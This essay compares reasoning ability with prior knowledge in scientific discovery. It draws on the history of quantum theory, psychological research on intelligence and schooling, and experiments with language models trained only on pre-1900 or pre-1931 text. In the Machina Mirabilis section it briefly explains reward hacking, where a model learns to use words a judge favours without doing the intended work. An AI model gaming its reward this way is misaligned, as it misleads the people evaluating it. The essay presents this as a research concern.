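By the early 1920s physicists had added a set of quantum rules to classical orbits. These rules gave the right energies for hydrogen, which has one electron, but failed for helium, which has two. In the summer of 1925 Heisenberg, then 23, abandoned orbits, which nobody had observed, and worked instead with the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit.

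An atom emits light when it passes from one state to another, so every frequency belongs to a pair of states. Heisenberg accordingly replaced the position of an electron with a table of numbers x(n, m), one for each pair of states n and m. To calculate an energy he needed the square of the position, and therefore a way of multiplying two such tables. He took it from a regularity in the measured frequencies: the frequency for passing from n to m equals the sum of the frequencies for passing from n to k and from k to m. A product that respects this rule has the form

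(xy)(n, m) = Σ x(n, k) × y(k, m)

where the sum runs over all intermediate states k. To see its strangest property, take an atom with just two states. Let x(1, 2) = 1 and y(2, 1) = 1, and let every other entry be zero. Then (xy)(1, 1) is x(1, 1) × y(1, 1) + x(1, 2) × y(2, 1), which is 1. But (yx)(1, 1) is y(1, 1) × x(1, 1) + y(1, 2) × x(2, 1), which is 0. So x times y differs from y times x, as never happens with ordinary numbers. Heisenberg noticed this and regarded it as a difficulty for his theory.

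Heisenberg gave the paper to Max Born, his professor in Göttingen, who puzzled over the rule for some days before recognizing it from a mathematics course he had taken as a student. Mathematicians call such tables matrices, and Arthur Cayley had set out their algebra in 1858, but Heisenberg had not known what a matrix was. Within about two months, Born and his assistant Pascual Jordan had rewritten the theory in matrix form and made the property that troubled Heisenberg a basic law by deriving the relation xp − px = ih/2π between position x and momentum p (i is the square root of −1).

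The episode is good evidence that reasoning can make up for a missing concept. Heisenberg would have scored zero on a written test about matrices, yet he constructed their multiplication rule because his problem required it. But he had plenty of other knowledge to build on: how to write a vibration as a sum of simple vibrations, the rule for combining frequencies, and several years of work on how atoms scatter light. He had applied his rule to only a few simple systems when Born and Jordan, who already knew matrices, found its general form. Knowing about matrices was not necessary for the first step, but it made the next ones much faster.

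The mathematics physicists already knew also affected which version of the theory they preferred. In early 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a wave equation for the electron and soon showed that it gave the same results as the matrices. Many physicists took it up with relief, because they had used differential equations since they were students.

### Whether old and new theories share a language

Kuhn is better known for his general claim, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that theories on either side of a scientific revolution are incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn held that rival theories similarly lack a common language into which both can be translated without loss, and to some extent lack common standards for what counts as a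 good solution. He later narrowed the claim to small groups of connected terms whose meanings change together.

In classical mechanics, the state of an electron is its position and velocity. In quantum mechanics, no state has exact values of both, so a physicist cannot translate "the state of the electron" word for word from one theory to the other. Kuhn also pointed to Planck's vocabulary. Around 1910, when Planck had accepted that the energy really jumps, he replaced "resonators" with "oscillators" and energy "elements" with "quanta". A resonator responds gradually to whatever reaches it, like a string that hums when someone sings near it, so the word no longer suited something whose energy changes in jumps.

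Physicists of Planck's age who were raised on the old theory learned the new one and taught it, so "incommensurable" cannot mean "impossible to communicate". By 1921, four years before Heisenberg's paper, students could buy Fritz Reiche's textbook on quantum theory, and professors and specialists read such books too (Gearhart 2013, *Fritz Reiche's 1921 Quantum Theory Textbook*). Universities still teach classical mechanics before quantum mechanics, and researchers have taught quantum theory to teenagers. Kuhn himself wrote a long book explaining to modern readers how Planck thought before the change.

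Kuhn would answer that learning a language is different from translating it. A bilingual person can understand a sentence in one language and still find no exact equivalent in the other. With this answer Kuhn can keep his claim about translation, but he can't also suggest that people were unable to pass the new concepts on. Classical and quantum physicists also had more in common than the strong version of incommensurability implies. At hν = 0.1 kT their formulas for a mode's energy differ by only 5%, and by less at lower frequencies. Millikan measured the slope in Einstein's equation while rejecting Einstein's explanation of it, so the two men evidently agreed about what the experiment measured.

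The historical record supports only the modest claim that learning quantum concepts took more than adding facts to what physicists already knew, because some old terms had to change their meaning. This probably slowed learning for people with long training in classical physics, though the record contains no measurement of how much.

### Whether new ideas have to wait for funerals

Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. He was looking back at a dispute over the theory of heat, but others have since treated the remark as a general principle. If it always held, able adults could not, or at least would not, replace the concepts they were trained in.

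The historian and philosopher of biology David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested Planck's principle in 1978 on the reception of Darwin. They compared the ages of 67 British scientists who were active when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859 with whether and when they accepted evolution over the next ten years. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) cites a study that found the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics more readily than younger ones, perhaps because secure jobs made it safe to hold unorthodox views. The paper describes the evidence on the principle as mixed overall.

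*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the largest test to use actual deaths. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. Software grouped articles on similar topics around each scientist's recent papers, which gave 3,076 small subfields. The researchers matched these with 31,142 subfields around eminent scientists of similar age who were still alive, and compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death.

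Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6%. These newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield and drew on different literature. The number of their papers that were among the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%. The study concludes that outsiders had stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in person. Eminent scientists did not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

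This evidence supports Planck's observation about fields better than it supports his explanation. Azoulay and colleagues counted who published in a subfield, but did not test whether the eminent scientists could have understood or accepted the newcomers' ideas. They chose biomedicine because its researchers had worked steadily within an agreed framework, without a revolution. Neither they nor Hull's group studied quantum physics.

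Work on age and originality addresses a different question. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Pittwire (2026) reports a study from Pittsburgh and Chicago in which older scientists produced fewer ideas that disrupted their fields, and gives as an example Einstein, who spent his later career opposing quantum mechanics. But Einstein understood the theory. In 1935, with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, he drew out a consequence of it, now called entanglement, that most of its supporters had overlooked. Someone can understand a concept well enough to find new results with it and still reject it as a final account of nature.

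### Why the record cannot separate the causes

Crediting the discovery of 1900 to any single cause requires guessing what would have happened without it. No controlled experiment gave the new measurements to one group of physicists and withheld them from another of equal ability, and other things changed at the same time. Kaiser describes how the German government founded a physical and technical institute in Berlin to help industry, and how one of its early tasks was to compare electric lamps for street lighting. This required its researchers to measure the light of glowing bodies with unusual precision. Planck worked nearby in one of the first German professorships devoted to theoretical physics, and he knew the experimenters personally. The same decades also brought Boltzmann's statistics, more university posts and faster contact between laboratories.

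*Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* argues that nobody but Planck could have made his advance when he did, though this is a guess. The later theory seems not to have depended on one person, because Heisenberg and Schrödinger reached equivalent results by different routes within a year of each other, in 1925 and 1926. When several people find the same thing at nearly the same time, shared knowledge is probably a large part of the reason. But both men were exceptionally able, and thousands of physicists who read the same journals found neither version.

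The record is also biased towards success. Historians study Heisenberg because his improvised rule worked, and people who improvised rules that failed mostly left no trace, so nobody can say how often intelligence makes up for a missing concept. Finding out would require repeating the situation many times with the same evidence and without the later concepts. Researchers are now attempting this by giving language models the evidence that Planck and Einstein had.

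## Studies of people: ability and knowledge measured apart

Psychologists cannot test Newton, but they have tested millions of people over more than a century, and many of their tests are designed to measure ability and knowledge separately. The results bear on two assumptions behind the comparison of Newton with a modern student: that ability and knowledge can differ within the same person, and that people in 1700 were about as able as people are now.

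### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction between fluid intelligence (reasoning) and crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge) in 1943 and later developed the theory with his student John Horn.

Questions about vocabulary or capital cities test crystallized intelligence. The best-known fluid test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, shows a grid of abstract patterns with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses the pattern that completes it. In an easy item, each row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle, with the shading getting darker from left to right. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) defines fluid tests as tasks that people can solve with "(virtually) no prior knowledge". The word "virtually" is needed because the test-taker has to know that such puzzles have rules and that the rules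 run along rows and columns.

People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other. In the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test, the scores for verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, which roughly match crystallized and fluid intelligence, have a correlation of about 0.6. The population average on both scales is 100, so at that correlation people who score 130 on one average about 118 on the other. Many people are still clearly better at one than the other.

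Fluid and crystallized ability also change differently with age. Horn and Cattell reported in 1967, from tests of people aged 14 to 61, that older groups did worse on fluid tests and better on crystallized ones. Comparing age groups exaggerates the decline, because the older people grew up in an earlier period, when scores were lower at every age. Fluid scores rose by about 0.41 points a year over most of the twentieth century, so people born forty years apart could differ by 16 points without any effect of ageing. Studies that follow the same people for decades find a later decline in fluid ability but confirm that vocabulary holds up much better.

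Cattell explained the correlation between the two abilities by what he called investment. Children use their fluid ability to learn reading, arithmetic and everything after that, and what they learn becomes crystallized intelligence. How much they learn also depends on schooling and interest, so two people with equal fluid ability can end up knowing very different amounts.

Kvist and Gustafsson tested this idea in 2008 with 17 tests taken by about 3,500 adults in Sweden, who were either born there or had immigrated from elsewhere in Europe or from other continents. Within each of these three groups, fluid intelligence was almost indistinguishable from general ability, the statistical factor common to all the tests. When the groups were pooled, the correlation between the two fell to 0.83. Cattell's theory predicts this, because people in the same group had fairly similar chances to learn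 and people in different groups did not. Unequal opportunities weaken the link between how well people reason and what they know, and the gap in opportunity between Newton and a student of 2026 is far larger than the gap between any two people in Sweden.

### Whether earlier generations were less able

Publishers of IQ tests give each new edition to a sample of the population and set that sample's average score to 100. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that each new sample did better than the previous one when both took the same test. Psychologists call this rise in scores the Flynn effect.

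Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by 2.8 points a decade overall, or about 30 points over the whole period. By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 70, lower than about 98% of people now. Scores rose by 4.1 points a decade on fluid tests and 2.1 on crystallized ones. The larger gain on fluid tests is surprising, since they supposedly need no knowledge.

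If scores had risen at the same rate since 1700, the average person in 1700 would have had an IQ of about 12. But people then ran farms, ships and law courts, so they cannot have been that incapable. Either the rise began recently, or the tests partly measure something other than ability in the ordinary sense.

Flynn preferred the second explanation. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007) he argued that school and modern work had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases. A typical test question is what dogs and rabbits have in common. People today answer that both are mammals, but Flynn suggested that an American of 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true but earns fewer points.

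He also drew on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told villagers that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears are there. Many villagers without schooling refused to draw a conclusion about a place they had never seen, though they reasoned well about matters they knew. Villagers with even a little schooling usually gave the expected answer. It seems unlikely that a year or two of lessons had transformed their general ability, so they had probably learned to accept a premise for the sake of argument.

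Some of the proposed causes, however, would change ability itself. Better nutrition, less childhood disease and less lead in the blood could all help brains develop. Pietschnig and Voracek note that scores have risen even among children too young for school, so schooling cannot explain the whole effect. They also found that gains slowed from about 0.72 points a year between the world wars to 0.21 during the Second World War, and suggest hunger and stress as possible reasons. But they did not test this, and the war also closed schools.

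If general ability had risen, scores should have risen most on the tests that measure it best. Pietschnig and Voracek found the opposite, but they had classified fluid tests as the poorest measures of general ability, and Kvist and Gustafsson's results suggest that fluid tests are among the best. *To g or Not to g?* compared individual subtests instead of broad categories, using scores from 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose, but not in proportion to how well each subtest measured general ability. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* also found uneven changes among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, whose scores after 1992 rose on most subtests but fell on verbal analogies. These results favour Flynn's view that particular skills changed, though they don't rule out some gain in general ability.

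The rise has since slowed and in places reversed. According to Pietschnig and Voracek, crystallized scores hardly moved between 1987 and 2011, while fluid scores rose at about half their earlier rate. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. In Norway, the economists Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) compared brothers who took the same military test in different years. The differences between brothers showed both the earlier rise and the later fall, so changes in which families had children cannot be the main cause. Something in the environment must have changed within a few years, possibly teaching, reading habits or health. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats a warning that higher scores do not make younger generations "smarter" in practice.

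Intelligence tests date only from 1905, so none of this shows that people in 1700 had the same average ability as people now. Poor nutrition and disease may well have held many of them back. But we can infer little about one exceptional person from an average, and Newton had enough to eat and a Cambridge education. If Flynn is right, an ordinary person from 1700 might do badly on a modern test of fluid intelligence for lack of habits that children now pick up at school, and a psychologist who didn't know the person's history would mistake this for low ability.

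### What schooling does to test scores

People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but this alone doesn't show that education raises scores, because people who score well as children also stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 28 studies that try to separate the two. These studies cover 615,812 people and use one of three methods:

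- Some compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. They are nearly the same age, but one group has had an extra year of lessons.
- Others use changes in the law. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, in some areas earlier than in others. Researchers estimated from the later test scores of over 100,000 men that each extra year was worth 3.7 IQ points.
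- The rest follow people for decades and compare those who had equal scores in childhood but went on to have different amounts of education.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* summarizes the average gains per year of education as 5.2 points with the first method, 2.1 with the second and 1.2 with the third. The methods cover different stages of education, from starting school to university, so the figures measure slightly different things. The third method is the weakest because a childhood test measures ability imperfectly. People with equal scores still differ somewhat in ability, and the abler ones are more likely to go to university. Some of the 1.2 points therefore probably reflects ability they already had rather than what they learned at university.

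Of the 142 effects that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob analysed, 110 came from fluid tests. They found gains in every broad type of ability, and the gains lasted into old age. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* cites a much-quoted definition in which the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote that intelligence is "not merely book learning". She may be right, but book learning raises the scores that psychologists use to measure intelligence. Cattell's investment theory describes how fluid ability produces knowledge, and these studies show an effect in the other direction.

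*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* gives several possible reasons for this. Schools teach strategies for solving problems and taking tests, and they may also exercise memory and reasoning more than work or unemployment would. Whether the pupil becomes more able depends on which reason is right. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined this question using data from about 1,100 Scots tested at age 11 and again at about 70. Education seemed to improve particular skills directly, without raising the general factor common to the tests. So schooling may make people better at many kinds of problem without improving a single all-purpose ability.

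### When knowledge outweighs ability

Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie (1988) directly compared the effects of reading skill and knowledge. They divided 64 American pupils aged about 12 to 14 into four equal groups, according to whether they read well or badly and whether they knew much or little about baseball. All the pupils read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it with wooden figures on a model field and summarized it in words.

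Poor readers who knew baseball did better than good readers who did not. Among pupils with equal knowledge of the game, reading ability made no reliable difference. When a text mentions a runner on first base and a ground ball to the shortstop, a reader who knows the game expects a double play and remembers the next sentence as the outcome of that play. A good reader without that knowledge understands each word but has to memorize the events one by one.

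Reading skill differs from general ability, but Schneider, Körkel and Weinert found a similar result a year later using intelligence-type tests. German schoolchildren read a story about football, and those who knew the game but had low test scores remembered more than children with high scores who didn't know it.

Chase and Simon's 1973 chess experiment shows how specific such an advantage can be. A master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked at a chess position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later experiments found a small advantage for masters with random positions too. The master had an ordinary memory for pieces on a board but recognized familiar groups, such as a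 castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each group as a single unit.

Physicists recognize more abstract groups. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to put ramp problems in one pile and spring problems in another. The doctoral students grouped a ramp problem with a spring problem if the conservation of energy solved both. The undergraduates had also studied energy conservation and could state the law, but they did not yet use it to group problems. Similarly, a student can know that light comes in quanta and still fail to notice that a new problem requires that idea.

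These studies used tasks where knowledge helps a great deal, and those of chess and physics did not measure general ability at all, so they do not show that ability hardly matters once someone knows a subject. Hambrick and Engle (2002) tested adults with a wide range of baseball knowledge and working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them. The adults answered questions about simulated radio broadcasts of games. Knowledge made the larger difference, but people with better working memory also remembered more, including those who already knew a lot about baseball. Ability therefore seems to help even when people have the relevant knowledge. These experiments also measured how people use what they know rather than how they learn, and someone who remembers a football story well may still be slow to learn the rules of a new sport.

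### Quantum theory in pictures

If prior knowledge matters this much, one way to make a subject easier is to require less of it. The trial that taught quantum theory to British teenagers through diagrams tried to do this. Before it began, Dündar-Coecke, Yeh and colleagues (2023) listed the usual prerequisites in *Quantum Picturalism*, including complex numbers, probability and matrix multiplication. In England, schools teach matrices only in the most advanced mathematics course, which about 5% of A-level students in state schools took in 2021.

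The usual notation needs matrices because a system of several qubits (quantum systems with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1) has many amplitudes. Four qubits have 2⁴ = 16 amplitudes, so an operation on them is a 16-by-16 matrix of complex numbers. One exam question in the trial would have required three such matrices. In the diagrams, the qubits are wires and the operations are coloured dots on them, called spiders, some marked with angles. When a wire connects two dots of the same colour, they merge and their angles add, so dots marked 30 and 60 degrees become one marked 90. When two wires connect dots of different colours, both wires disappear. With a few more rules like these, a student can simplify a diagram until the answer is visible. Mathematicians have proved that such rules are enough to derive every true equation between diagrams of qubits, so the diagrams are a complete method of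 calculation.

*Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which pupils aged 16 to 18 had 16 hours of online teaching over eight weeks. They learned about entanglement, measurement, quantum circuits and teleportation (transferring a quantum state from one place to another). They then had three weeks to complete an exam at home with a sheet of the rules. Nearly all the questions came from past postgraduate exams at Oxford. The researchers reworded them to match the course and left out the parts that asked for probabilities.

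The trial's participants were selected less randomly than the short account in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* suggests. The researchers advertised through social media and about 26 schools, and received 734 applications. They removed ineligible applicants, asked the rest to confirm that they could attend, and drew 75 at random from those who did, subject to fluent English, two free hours a week and a balance of boys and girls. Some dropped out, others joined from the waiting list, and 54 finished. Most knew little about quantum theory beforehand, but about a quarter attended grammar schools, which choose pupils by an entrance exam.

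The published rates, 82% passing and 48% earning a distinction, also exclude exams that the researchers discarded because of wrong answers to a two-part "canary" question. That question mostly asked for definitions from the course, to catch pupils who had made little effort. Among all 54 pupils, 36 (67%) reached the pass mark of 50 and 20 (37%) earned a distinction. Fifteen scored below 40. The two main markers, Bob Coecke and Aleks Kissinger, had helped to develop the method, though they marked anonymous scripts without seeing each other's marks. Quantinuum, which employed several of the researchers, paid for the study.

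The trial had no control group of similar pupils taught with matrices for the same number of hours, so the researchers could not tell how much the diagrams helped. Coecke had earlier predicted that school pupils using pictures would outperform their own teachers using the standard notation, according to *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021), but the trial did not test this.

Dündar-Coecke and colleagues report that exam marks were not reliably related to school grades in mathematics, and suggest that the method may work for pupils without conventional ability in science. But the correlation was 0.27 among the 37 pupils with known grades, and a sample of that size would often miss a real correlation that strong. The pupils also took no intelligence test, so the trial cannot show whether abler pupils learned faster.

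Even without a control group, the trial shows that some teenagers can do certain postgraduate calculations without knowing what a matrix is. They could not have started these calculations in the usual notation. Much of what people find difficult about quantum theory may therefore be its notation. The course assumed only that pupils could add angles in degrees, which Newton could do. He could probably have learned this part of the theory within a few weeks if someone had been there to teach him.

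What the pupils understood is less clear. Under one of the picture rules, two boxes in a row on the same wire cancel and leave a plain wire. Each box mixes the amplitudes of 0 and 1, and the boxes cancel because positive and negative amplitudes interfere, but a pupil can apply the rule correctly without learning this. One participant said that the course "could have covered more understanding of how the system connects to physics."

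The course also left out the Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change continuously over time. *Making Quantum Accessible* (2025), a review of teaching methods, says the approach's main disadvantage is that it covers quantum computing and circuits but not necessarily wider quantum phenomena. A pupil could earn a distinction in this course without learning why a hot oven does not fill with ultraviolet light. The new notation made one part of quantum theory much easier to learn, but there is no evidence yet that it would do the same for the rest.

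### Nobody to test without knowledge

Everyone in these studies reasoned with some knowledge, because nobody is entirely without it. Even a teenager who has never heard of a qubit has spent over ten years in school, has probably seen a circuit diagram, and knows how to follow arbitrary rules for the sake of an exercise. Luria's villagers show that not everyone has this last habit.

Cattell designed his Culture Fair Intelligence Test of 1949 to reduce the influence of language and schooling by using abstract shapes. But over the twentieth century, scores on fluid tests like this one rose faster than scores on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. Replacing words with shapes evidently does not make a test independent of when people grew up.

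Researchers can still compare people who are similar except in one small area of knowledge, as Recht and Leslie did with baseball. These comparisons show that ability and particular knowledge have separate effects, but not how well anyone would reason without most of their knowledge. Two adults who differed only in ability would need to have learned from exactly the same experiences all their lives, and even twins raised in one house have not.

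## Experiments with language models that know only old texts

Developers can train two language models on the same text, or on two collections that differ only in the year they end. No two people have lives that similar. If a model's training text stops at the end of 1899, researchers know why it lacks the concept of a quantum and can study how well it reasons without it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing machines for general intelligence by training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He described the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper that draws on reporting in *Nature*. A year earlier, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had argued in *The Einstein Test*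 that the ability to produce insights like relativity should count as a significant feature of machine superintelligence.

A model with this cutoff would start with much of the relevant physics. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and by 1911 he had argued that gravity must bend light. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The model would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and find the equations for it. An examiner could check the result numerically, because general relativity accounts for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds and bends starlight near the Sun about twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911.

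### What a cutoff makes possible

Physicists discovered the quantum only once, but an experimenter with a vintage model can repeat the situation thousands of times. She can give some copies the new measurements of 1900 and withhold them from others, or include Boltzmann's 1877 paper in one model's training text and leave it out of another's. She can also estimate how often a model succeeds. If a model finds the quantum in one attempt out of a thousand, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But somebody then has to pick the right answer from about 3,000 candidates, and in 1900 only further experiments could have identified it.

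*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1899, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially where the link between the question and that knowledge is indirect. A modern model may also remember how an episode ended. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), one model did much better at picking the successful theory when it could recognize the case.

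Some writers expect a vintage model to fail whatever its size. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who imagines asking a very clever AI in ancient Greece how to land on the moon and being told that the moon is a god. The article concludes that language models cannot write about breakthroughs that have yet to happen. This argument underestimates how much disagreement old texts contain. The Greek philosopher Anaxagoras taught that the moon was made of earth, so an AI trained on ancient Greek texts would have had more than one view of the moon to draw on.

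Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more careful argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. An astronomer uses deduction to calculate the next eclipse from the laws of motion, and induction to expect one because eclipses have come at regular intervals. Whoever first proposed that the Moon was blocking the Sun used abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain what people see. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it could not have formed those assumptions, because they were premises rather than conclusions it could deduce, and there was too little relevant data for induction.

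Zahavy's argument about data applies better to gravity than to the quantum. Planck found his formula by fitting measurements, and a model that was good only at induction might get that far. His next step, dividing energy into elements of fixed size, did not follow from the measurements in the same way. Zahavy trained no vintage model for his position paper, so his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such steps is a prediction, and Hassabis's test is one way to check it.

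### Machina Mirabilis

The independent researcher Michael Hla tried the experiment on quantum physics itself. In 2026 he published Machina Mirabilis, a project built around GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text, which he filtered to remove material from after 1900.

After general pretraining, Hla trained the model further on physics texts from before 1900, so that it would see far more physics than an ordinary library supplies. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a version that went through these texts five times. He then trained it on examples of questions and answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model wrote answers to problems, a modern language model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

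Hla's prompts described observations that led physicists to the new theories, including black-body radiation (the light in the hot oven) and the photoelectric effect. For relativity, he also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator who cannot tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor.

The model mostly failed. Its sentences sounded like nineteenth-century physics but usually lacked a consistent argument. Its most striking answer, as 张 reports it, was that in the photoelectric effect light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to Einstein's wording, but unless each pulse has a definite energy, hν, the idea yields none of his predictions about the electrons.

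The answer may not have been new, either. In 1897 the British physicist George Stokes suggested that X-rays consist of a great many independent pulses in the ether, and physicists discussed the idea widely. A model trained on thousands of pages of late Victorian physics might well apply that phrase to light. Hla worried more generally that his model was parroting its sources rather than reasoning from the observations. One could test this by searching the training text for similar sentences, or by asking the model what its pulses imply for a metal it has not been told about.

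He also worried about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the judge is supposed to reward. If answers with words like "discrete" and "indivisible" tend to score well, the model can learn to use those words about everything. A modern judge can also pass on knowledge of later physics through its choices. If it picks the best of 16 answers a thousand times, each choice can carry up to 4 bits of information, for a total of up to 4,000 bits, about as much as a paragraph of 500 characters. In practice, most of that information would probably concern style and clarity, but one sentence would be enough to reveal the idea of the light quantum.

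Hla's third doubt was that he had written the prompts with hindsight. Physicists in 1899 could not explain the heat capacities of gases, the pattern of lines in the light of glowing elements, or where radioactive substances got their energy, and nobody could tell them which puzzle was worth ten years of work. A prompt that describes only the photoelectric effect, and only the features that turned out to matter, already contains part of the discovery. The elevator prompt provides even more help, because Einstein devised such thought experiments as part of his own reasoning.

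Even without these doubts, the model was weak. It scored 0.14 on a general test of language ability, compared with 0.26 for a model trained on modern data, and nobody would expect even that stronger model to discover quantum physics.

### Talkie and its modern twin

A low score like this could come from the age of the training text, the small amount of it, or the size of the model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) took a step towards separating these causes in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents, court decisions and scientific journals. They chose this cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything published before then. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web.

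The twin did better than talkie on standard tests on average. Some of the questions assume things that nobody knew in 1930, and when the researchers removed them, the gap shrank by roughly half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and on working with numbers, but talkie did worse on questions of knowledge. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining gap, though they have not shown how much each contributes.

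Talkie cannot be used to test whether a model would discover quantum theory, because the theory was already in print before its cutoff at the end of 1930. The researchers suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines or the patents for the helicopter and photocopying. So far, their most direct test of reasoning on new material uses Python, a programming language released in 1991. They put several example programs in the prompt and asked the model to write a new one, giving it 100 attempts at each problem.

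All of talkie's correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. For the best of them, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z", so that "y" becomes "d". Talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It is some evidence, but such ciphers are far older than computers, and talkie's training text probably described them. The notation may therefore have been less familiar to it than the idea. A hundred attempts also make success much more likely, since a model that gets a problem right only 3% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one correct answer in a hundred. The modern twin solved far more problems, but its training text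 included code. The researchers also found that vintage models improve slowly but steadily on this test as they get larger.

This modest result bears on the difference between discovering and understanding. Talkie received examples of a new notation, Python, and had to use them in a case they did not cover, but it did not have to invent the notation. The British teenagers did something similar with their diagrams of qubits. Talkie did succeed, but only to a very limited extent.

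Talkie also knows much less about its own period than one might expect. *Chronologic* (2026) tested several models on questions about the past. Talkie came first when the test measured how much probability a model gave to authentic period text rather than to alternatives. But when the models had to produce answers, the chat version of talkie got 23% of the knowledge questions right, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98%. Gemini would be the better source on the physics of 1930, but it also knows later physics.

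### Later knowledge in old texts

Hassabis's test needs training data with no trace of the answer, which is hard to achieve. Talkie's answers correctly name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, though its training text was supposed to end before he took office. Its answers also contain some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge.

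Later knowledge can leak into a collection of old texts without any obvious mistake. A catalogue may give the wrong year for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes to an old one. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, found while building TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff. Catalogues sometimes date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a text from before 1914. The paper traces TypewriterLM's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this kind of error.

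Filters help, but a simple one also removes genuine old text. A filter that discarded every document containing the word "quantum" would remove many Victorian law reports, because lawyers spoke of the quantum of damages long before Planck. Levine and colleagues instead trained a program to judge each document by short sequences of words that suggest a later date, but some information about Roosevelt still got through. Hla states in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the training text for his standard model includes some material from after 1900, so he also built a stricter version.

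To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events from before and after their cutoffs. For events before the cutoff, the best chat version of talkie gave a fully correct answer, including the year, 34.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the best chat version of TypewriterLM and 5.6% for that of GPT-1900. For events after the cutoff, the figure was never above 0.1%. When the year was ignored, talkie's figure for these later events reached 0.9%.

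These low rates are weak evidence that the training text is free of leaks, because a model that recalls only one in eighteen of the events it was supposed to learn about would also fail to recall most of what had leaked. The average rate also matters little for a test of discovery, since a single leaked paragraph about light quanta could spoil it. A successful answer would therefore prove very little until somebody had searched the training text for its source.

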